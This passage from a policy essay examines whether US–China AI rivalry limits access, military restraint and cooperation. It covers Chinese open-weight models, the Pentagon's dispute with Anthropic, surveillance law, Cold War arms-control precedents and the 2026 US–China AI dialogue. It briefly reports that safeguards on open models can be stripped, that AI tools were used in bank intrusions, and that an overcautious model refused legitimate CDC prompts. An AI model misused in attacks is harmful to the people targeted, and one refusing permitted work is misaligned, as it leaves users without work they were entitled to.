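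- Those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating.
- Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 2 to 6 percent less than they otherwise would have.
- Scientists in China cited American work much less, but their own output did not fall. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

Many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so Britain, Canada and Australia may have gained some of them.

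Fear explains part of this. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. By then the Justice Department had spent three years looking for Chinese espionage in universities under its China Initiative. About 72 percent of the scientists did not feel safe as researchers, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants were avoiding them. Worried people are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares were probably lower.

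These losses are modest and fit the weaker version of the claim. They occurred across all of science during a trade dispute and a spy hunt, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has yet measured how much AI research the world has lost since 2022.

### Cheap models from China

Rivalry has also made advanced AI models much cheaper for other countries than they would otherwise have been. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run them without asking the developer. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a 2025 model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions.

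Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. It is a quick way to win users from a better-known competitor, and Meta did it in the United States before DeepSeek was famous. Export controls may have added another reason, because a company that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can let them run the model on their own chips. The state has also encouraged it. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers keep prices low while they lose money.

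American politicians have started to respond in kind. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models. If these efforts succeed, a clinic in Ghana will be able to choose between two cheap models, each backed by a government that wants the clinic to use it. Together with American export packages and China's promises to developing countries, this competition seems to improve access to AI.

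Something similar happened in the Cold War. In the 1960s, the United States declined to finance a state-owned steel plant at Bokaro in India, so the Soviet Union helped build it.

### The House chairmen's report

The same models have alarmed lawmakers in Washington. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, published the results of a seven-month joint investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies, from start-ups to Fortune 500 firms, use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used them for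 tasks such as customer assistance and programming. These companies could afford American models, and their choice of Chinese ones is good evidence of how much the Chinese models have widened access.

The chairmen fear dependence on Chinese AI models, which they compare to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since people can rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also point out that the terms for using the models are already changing. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

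The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, whereas a telecoms network needs spare parts and a customer of a foreign cloud can suddenly lose access. The risk is losing access to later models, because AI improves so quickly that users who cannot get new versions soon fall behind.

Their argument about safety is stronger. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because the Zhipu model's weights are open, anybody with enough hardware could now have something similar to Mythos, which the European Union had been negotiating to use, but anyone can also remove the model's safeguards for a few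 thousand dollars. In the autumn, attackers broke into several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source tool that, according to public reports, ran on a DeepSeek model.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. These restrictions would not stop anyone in Kenya or Peru from downloading Qwen, but they could affect other countries indirectly. A foreign firm that supplies the American government might have to give up Chinese models, and the chairmen want to work with allies on common rules. Washington similarly pressed its allies to remove Huawei's equipment. If Beijing also closed its best models, both governments would be limiting access, for security reasons, to models that their competition had helped make cheap.

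### What other countries want

Diane Coyle objects that the arms race metaphor reduces other countries' AI policy to choosing a side. In her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she accuses the United States of using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who cross it, citing a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. China also has leverage in Africa and Central Asia through the infrastructure it has financed there, so siding with either power leaves a country exposed. Coyle wants governments to support open-source models, buy from local suppliers where that builds useful skills, and enforce competition law against dominant technology companies.

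It is hard to know what a country controls in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compared 47 countries and territories across 137 possible positions in that chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, but only one involves work on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by a Vietnamese firm. Neither hosting the work nor being home to the company guarantees that a government has control. For example, Malaysia has data centres on its own soil, but many of their chips now need a licence from the US government.

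Poorer countries have more basic demands, which UNDP says include electricity, training, and data in their own languages. Nigeria is developing a model that works in five indigenous languages, and the African Union has its own AI strategy. UNDP quotes a plea for "data that speaks to Africa itself". Neither superpower will supply that data as a by-product of competing with the other, though a free model that Nigerian engineers can adapt makes their work much cheaper.

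Coyle's argument is strongest for middle powers that want to own part of the technology, because the licences affect them. It is weaker for countries that mainly want to use AI. They benefit when two suppliers compete to offer them better terms, as long as neither demands exclusivity.

### Less access or different suppliers

So far, rivalry has changed who supplies AI, and on what terms, more than it has reduced the total supply. Hundreds of millions of people in developing countries have started using AI during the competition, which counts against the strict claim that rivalry keeps AI from the rest of the world. The weaker claim, that rivalry limits access, is right about hardware and scientific exchange, but current evidence suggests that rivalry has widened access to models.

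Economists could use the November rule to test whether rivalry reduces access to AI. They could compare chip imports in the five countries with those of similar countries that need no licence, such as the Philippines and Chile, and count American-owned and locally owned data centres separately. Rivalry has reduced access if the total falls behind, but has only changed who supplies the computing if just the locally owned centres do. Economists would also need import figures from before the rule, because BIS picked countries where imports were already unusual, and data on how many licences BIS refuses and how long the others take.

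For models, the most useful measure would be how many months after a leading model's release someone in a poor country can download or rent an equally good one at a price they can afford. Surveys of which models people there use would show how much of that access depends on China. If Beijing restricts access to China's best models and the wait gets longer, American companies could still make up the difference with cheap models of their own. If they don't, rivalry will have reversed much of the improvement in access it produced.

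## Whether one AI system can serve armies and the public

Armed forces mostly buy AI that companies built for the public, so the model that drafts letters for a clinic may also help plan an air strike. People who think defence and benign development can coexist have to explain what limits the military use. Limits can come from a contract, the company's own policy or the law. In 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers fought over which of these should set the limits.

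### What the Pentagon ordered

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The memo set up seven projects to make the armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). One develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

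Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification rules as possible "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The race models predict that competitors will trade safety for speed, though officials rarely state that trade-off as openly as Hegseth does.

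In the public text of the order, Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about software design. He writes that in such a race the Pentagon must be able to replace parts of its systems as fast as the commercial market does, so other companies have to be able to plug in new components without the original contractor's help. He names no rival country. The text shows that the order has a military purpose and that he believes there are rivals, but it doesn't show that anyone else's build-up prompted the order. The design rule matters more here than the phrase, because a customer that can easily replace a supplier can also refuse its conditions.

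The memo required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, or by 8 July. A company could no longer sell the Pentagon a model and keep its own list of forbidden uses.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had such a list. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written in August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account of the dispute from emails and sworn statements.

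American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the public one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted both bans when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and again in July 2025 when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

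An AI model made for the public can be a poor fit for government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous germs can look like preparations for an attack. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

The public version has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to behave well, separate software checks for harmful use and can intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore promises in a contract, and the company had no direct way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping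 them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude went onto GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Better models would weaken that reason. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and this concern would grow as models improve. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* gives the example of location, browsing and financial data from data brokers.

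On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and it had never been applied to an American company. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to keep.

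Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon asked for. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the armed forces could deal with Anthropic at all. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Capital Brief reported that ten companies backed by one investor had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

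Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the formal reasons afterwards in a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The serious argument behind this is that the president and Congress, whom voters choose, should make and change the rules for war and surveillance, rather than the unelected head of an AI company. An army with a dozen AI suppliers could also end up with a dozen sets of private rules, each vague in places where soldiers need a quick answer. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire automatically at an incoming aircraft before the captain could check whether the supplier's terms allow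 it.

A company may also use its power in ways that people who sympathise with Anthropic would dislike. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who think he should not have made that decision alone have some reason to side with Hegseth.

Michael made more specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. His third complaint was that, since nobody can fully inspect a large model, a company that disapproved of the Pentagon's work might secretly train the next version to behave differently.

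There is little evidence for most of this. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its two restrictions, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation in question. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, because a supplier can't check whether a contract is being followed inside a classified network. The only limits it can really enforce are those it trains into the model. But an army would consider a model unreliable if it might refuse an order during a battle. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces the risk of hidden changes but doesn't rule them out.

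Anthropic's best answer is that elections decide who commands the army, but not who has to work for it. A manufacturer can't choose the army's targets, but it can decline to make a particular weapon, and the army can buy from someone else. The two sides were closer on this than their public statements suggest, since Amodei had offered to leave. They went to court over whether the government could also punish the company for refusing.

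### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the armed forces were using AI in the conflict with Iran at the time but said that people made the final decisions.

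With one designation now suspended and the other in force, the Pentagon went on removing Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a week after Lin's injunction, the department reissued its removal order almost word for word, but without the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk". On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, telling them to report any Anthropic product in their systems by 1 August and remove it by 1 September, four weeks before the department's own deadline.

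By then the Pentagon had narrowed the ban to defence contracts, so the contractors could still use Claude for civilian clients. Even the narrower ban was hard to obey, because a company may not know which of its software suppliers use Claude.

Seven weeks after that letter, on 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She gave heavy weight to the timing, because the Pentagon had no record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. She also cited news reports that in April the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer model from the company that Michael had called hostile. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

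*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Members of the administration publicly disagreed about Anthropic's standing with the government. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had resolved its issues with the government, and Michael answered that the designation was still in effect.

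On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a security risk to build Claude further into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every large model is a black box, so that concern alone would let the Pentagon exclude any AI company it no longer trusted.

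On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Relations are not wholly hostile, though. Four days after the September ruling, Anthropic joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on AI safety.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that never raised such concerns, but some of them had done so in the past. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained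 on the company's blog that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google thus cited rivalry between states as a reason for giving up a published limit, which is direct evidence for the weaker version of the claim. But Google also wanted the business, and its executives may have found the geopolitical reason easier to give.

OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. According to eWeek, Sam Altman said on television that his company had the same red lines as Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his criticism alone doesn't establish that the safeguards were inadequate.

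The Pentagon has since signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms*. Contracts for classified work are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily compare the terms. But none of them has much room for a meaningful limit, because a promise to obey existing law adds no new restriction and a promise that goes further would conflict with Hegseth's January order.

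More than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to adopt the same limits as Anthropic. Some later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They did not stop the deals. A 2018 protest at Google had ended a contract, but that protest was much larger, and Google then had less reason to fear that a competitor would take its place.

### Whether competition overrode the limits

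Competition among suppliers seems to have mattered more than competition with China when the Pentagon replaced Claude. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned a foreign rival when they announced the ban, and a government without rivals could also object to a supplier's conditions. Hegseth did justify the "any lawful use" rule as part of a race, but he could enforce it because other companies were ready to replace Claude. The Pentagon moved nearly all its classified work to them within seven months. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, use worse models or force a company to comply.

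Outside the Pentagon, Anthropic's limits stayed in place, and the public could go on using Claude under them. Anthropic had feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it. Lin's injunction prevented most of that damage, and the government's lawyers pointed out that the company's value had risen. The courts and the market therefore allowed a company to refuse military work and stay in business, but they didn't protect anyone from the uses it had refused.

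From 2024 until early 2026, the armed forces and the public used closely related versions of one model, under restrictions that both the supplier and the Pentagon accepted. This counts against the strict version of the claim, though the evidence is weaker because nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it followed the restrictions.

### Civil-military fusion in China

A Chinese company could hardly have refused the army in public, sued the defence ministry and won in one of two courts. Xi Jinping made civil-military fusion a national strategy in 2015. Under it, the state tries to remove the barriers between civilian and military research so that each can use the other's work. In 2017 Xi took charge of a new commission to oversee the strategy, and a law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

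According to Jeffrey Ding, military-civil fusion works less well in practice than the looser American arrangements. But under the policy, officials decide whether the army can use a company's technology. They may fail to get what they want because they are disorganised or the army is a poor customer, but not because the company's terms of use forbid it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited all military use in its early licences, as did Meta in the licence for its open-weight Llama models. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese army nevertheless adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, and Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies days after this became public. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard open licence without the prohibition. A developer can do little to enforce a licence against an army it can't take to court, and it can't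 cut off access to a model it has already given away.

If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to supply the army on the government's terms, which would have brought the American system closer to China's. He excluded the company instead, which left it free to refuse those terms.

### The law on surveillance at home

Governments have turned military intelligence on their own citizens before. From 1945 to 1975, in a programme called Shamrock, the National Security Agency and its predecessors collected international telegrams from three American telegraph companies. They were looking for foreign intelligence, but they also read Americans' messages, and by the 1970s the agency was selecting about 150,000 messages a month for its analysts. The companies worried about prosecution and asked for assurances, then cooperated without a warrant.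 Congress did not outlaw such warrantless wiretapping until 1978, after a Senate inquiry had exposed the programme.

That law and several others still bind the American state, whatever an AI supplier permits.

| Limit | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | A warrant for most searches, including, since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, a week or more of location records from a phone company | Similar data that agencies buy from brokers |
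| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | A special court's approval to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence | Americans' messages to foreigners whom agencies monitor under a 2008 amendment |
| Posse Comitatus Act (1878) | Soldiers stay out of civilian law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution allows it | Police and civilian agencies that use the same AI |
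| Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's intelligence rules | Restrictions on collecting and keeping information about Americans | Changes by a later president, and looser treatment of information that anyone can buy |

Purchased data is the largest gap, and it was partly what concerned Anthropic about surveillance. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data, including Americans' data, and did not think it needed a warrant to search it.

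Until recently, the cost of labour also limited mass surveillance. If an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's purchased records into a profile, profiling 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts a full year. If an AI model can do the same work for ten cents a person, it would cost $34 million, about a sixth of the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. These figures are illustrative, but they show how AI could make mass surveillance practical without any change in the law.

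Autonomous weapons are subject to even less legislation. The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is the department's own policy, so in principle its Barrier Removal Board could waive it. As Constantin points out, the European Union's AI law excludes defence entirely, so Europeans may be no better protected.

"Any lawful use" is therefore a strict limit only where Congress has legislated. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying many kinds of personal data, but the Senate did not take it up. A law of this kind, or the ban on bulk purchases that Amodei proposed in June 2026, would remove much of the disagreement about surveillance. Elected authorities would have made the decision, as Hegseth says they should, and the limit would apply to every supplier,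 so no company could win a contract by being more willing than Anthropic to drop it.

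## Whether rivals can compete and still agree on limits

Congress can pass a law that binds every American supplier, but it can't bind the Chinese army, so limits on both sides require an agreement between rivals. If an arms race made such agreements impossible, the strict version of the claim would be well supported, at least for dangers that no country can handle alone. The Cold War is a good test because the United States and the Soviet Union were clearly in an arms race, and we now know how most of their agreements turned out.

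### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis that all countries eradicate it together. The assembly agreed a year later. Progress was slow until 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up the campaign and put an American, D. A. Henderson, in charge. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States gave money and epidemiologists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

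The smallpox agreement was unusually easy to check, and doing so didn't require inspecting military sites. Smallpox produces a distinctive rash and has no animal host, so it can't go undetected for long. Health workers went from house to house and paid rewards for reported cases, and international commissions declared a country free of the disease only after two years without a case.

The Soviet armed forces were also working on smallpox as a weapon. In 1971 an outbreak in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, infected ten people and killed three, probably after an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Soviet officials did not tell the WHO. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, says that the military stockpiled smallpox by the ton. His figures are hard to confirm, but he gives a plausible motive, which is that the virus became a better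 weapon once countries stopped vaccinating.

Two states in an arms race gave the world one of its greatest medical benefits, which is enough to refute the idea that arming rivals cannot cooperate for everyone's good. But one of them was preparing to exploit the result, so their cooperation is weak evidence that such rivals can be trusted.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote and inspect civilian nuclear power. The early checks were weak. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply the reactor that later made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreement gave inspectors no right to visit it. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and so denied that it had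 broken its promise.

By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had sponsored a stricter arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. India never joined, so its test did not violate the treaty. In response to the test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with other exporters on common rules for nuclear sales, a fair example of two rivals working together to correct a shared mistake.

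IAEA inspectors mostly measure how much nuclear material enters and leaves a plant. They also put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a state needs for one bomb, and designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much. This works at sites that a government has declared, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up wider inspection powers, which apply only in states that accept them.

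In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American protection also gave Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and bombs are expensive.

But the treaty did little to restrain its sponsors. The world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The two powers found it much easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. A similar agreement on AI might keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists without limiting what the American and Chinese armed forces build.

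### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further and banned a whole class of weapons for everyone. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug industry, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists thought the explanation plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military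 had caused the outbreak.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme in 1989 from a defector, the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik, about 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention. Negotiators later spent six years drafting an inspection system for it. The Bush administration rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

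Those two objections pull in opposite directions. More intrusive inspections would catch more cheats and expose more secrets.

### What makes a technology easy to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe built their theory of dual-use arms control on this conflict, in a 2023 article called *Dual Use Deception*. Put as a condition, let d be the access an inspector needs to detect a violation, and v the most access a state can grant without giving away other military secrets. The two sides can design an inspection system only if

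d ≤ v.

Their two tests of a technology affect opposite sides of this condition. If the military version looks like the civilian one, inspectors have to look closely at how people use it, so d rises. If the technology is deeply integrated, a close look also reveals many other things, so v falls. A technology that does badly on only one test can still be manageable, but if it does badly on both, no acceptable level of access is useful.

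| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration into the economy and armed forces | What states have managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but instruments can measure the difference | Low, in a few dedicated plants | A treaty with regular inspections |
| Biological | Very hard, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon | Fairly high, across drug companies, farms and universities | A total ban without inspections, which the Soviet Union broke |
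| AI | Very hard, because one model can do both jobs | Very high and rising | Pledges |

The theory fits these cases well, but it explains only whether states can check an agreement, and they also have to want one. A technology's position on the scales can also change. Nuclear material became easier to tell apart partly because governments paid for decades of work on instruments to measure it.

"AI" is also too broad a category. Software that plans supply routes runs on thousands of ordinary computers, and no inspector could tell the military copies from the rest. Training a frontier model looks more like nuclear technology because it takes an enormous data centre. By this reasoning, rivals have a better chance of limiting the training of the most capable models than of limiting what their armies do with existing ones. So far, the governments' pledges have mainly been about military use.

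### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, then went more than two years without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap remarkable given how fast the technology moved and how many incidents it caused. Xiao thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

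On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls. That was probably wise, since the two sides were not going to agree about chips. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a conversation in the same round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue. Trade talks are an odd place to discuss AI, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the discussion.

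Both governments published the result after Xi's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI as item seven. The two sides agree to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. They also agree on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

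The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in one term. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, since Trump calls all kinds of AI "super intelligence". But if the term is read as researchers use it, the American text would not cover any incident that has happened so far.

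Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz points out that nobody has said what each side would have to tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer is a useful test because nobody had ordered it. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had sent it. A prompt message from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake. But Washington could send one only if the company had noticed and reported the problem, and Beijing would have to believe it.

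A channel is also useless if nobody answers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a separate paragraph of the September agreement, the two armed forces promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although some analysts valued the working groups, which might keep future disputes from escalating.

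### The November round

Bessent raised expectations before the next meeting by saying that the US and China would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would have been progress, because each side could then have checked the other's claims about a model using the same methods.

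After the leaders met there on 19 November, the main result on AI that Bessent announced was instead the pledge about military decisions. He described it once as meaning that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as meaning that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human. These limits are very different. A drone that chooses its own target in the last seconds of flight breaks the first but may well comply with the second, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation.

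The Chinese account does not make clear which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication about the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, wording that could apply to a chatbot. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

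In the remarks AsiaOne reported after the trip, Bessent announced no shared tests or working alert channel. The leaders' next chance to agree on these is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

He insisted that competition would not affect the pledge. The week's events partly support him, because the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on the Monday and the two leaders still reached their agreement on the Thursday. The two governments can evidently arm, restrict trade and negotiate in the same week. But they conceded little, because neither army has to give up a weapon and neither government could easily catch the other cheating.

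### The UN talks and the summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks work by consensus, so any major military power can stop them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that urged the negotiators to finish their work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The negotiators had until a review conference in November 2026, to which Pope Leo addressed his appeal, to agree on the elements of a text.

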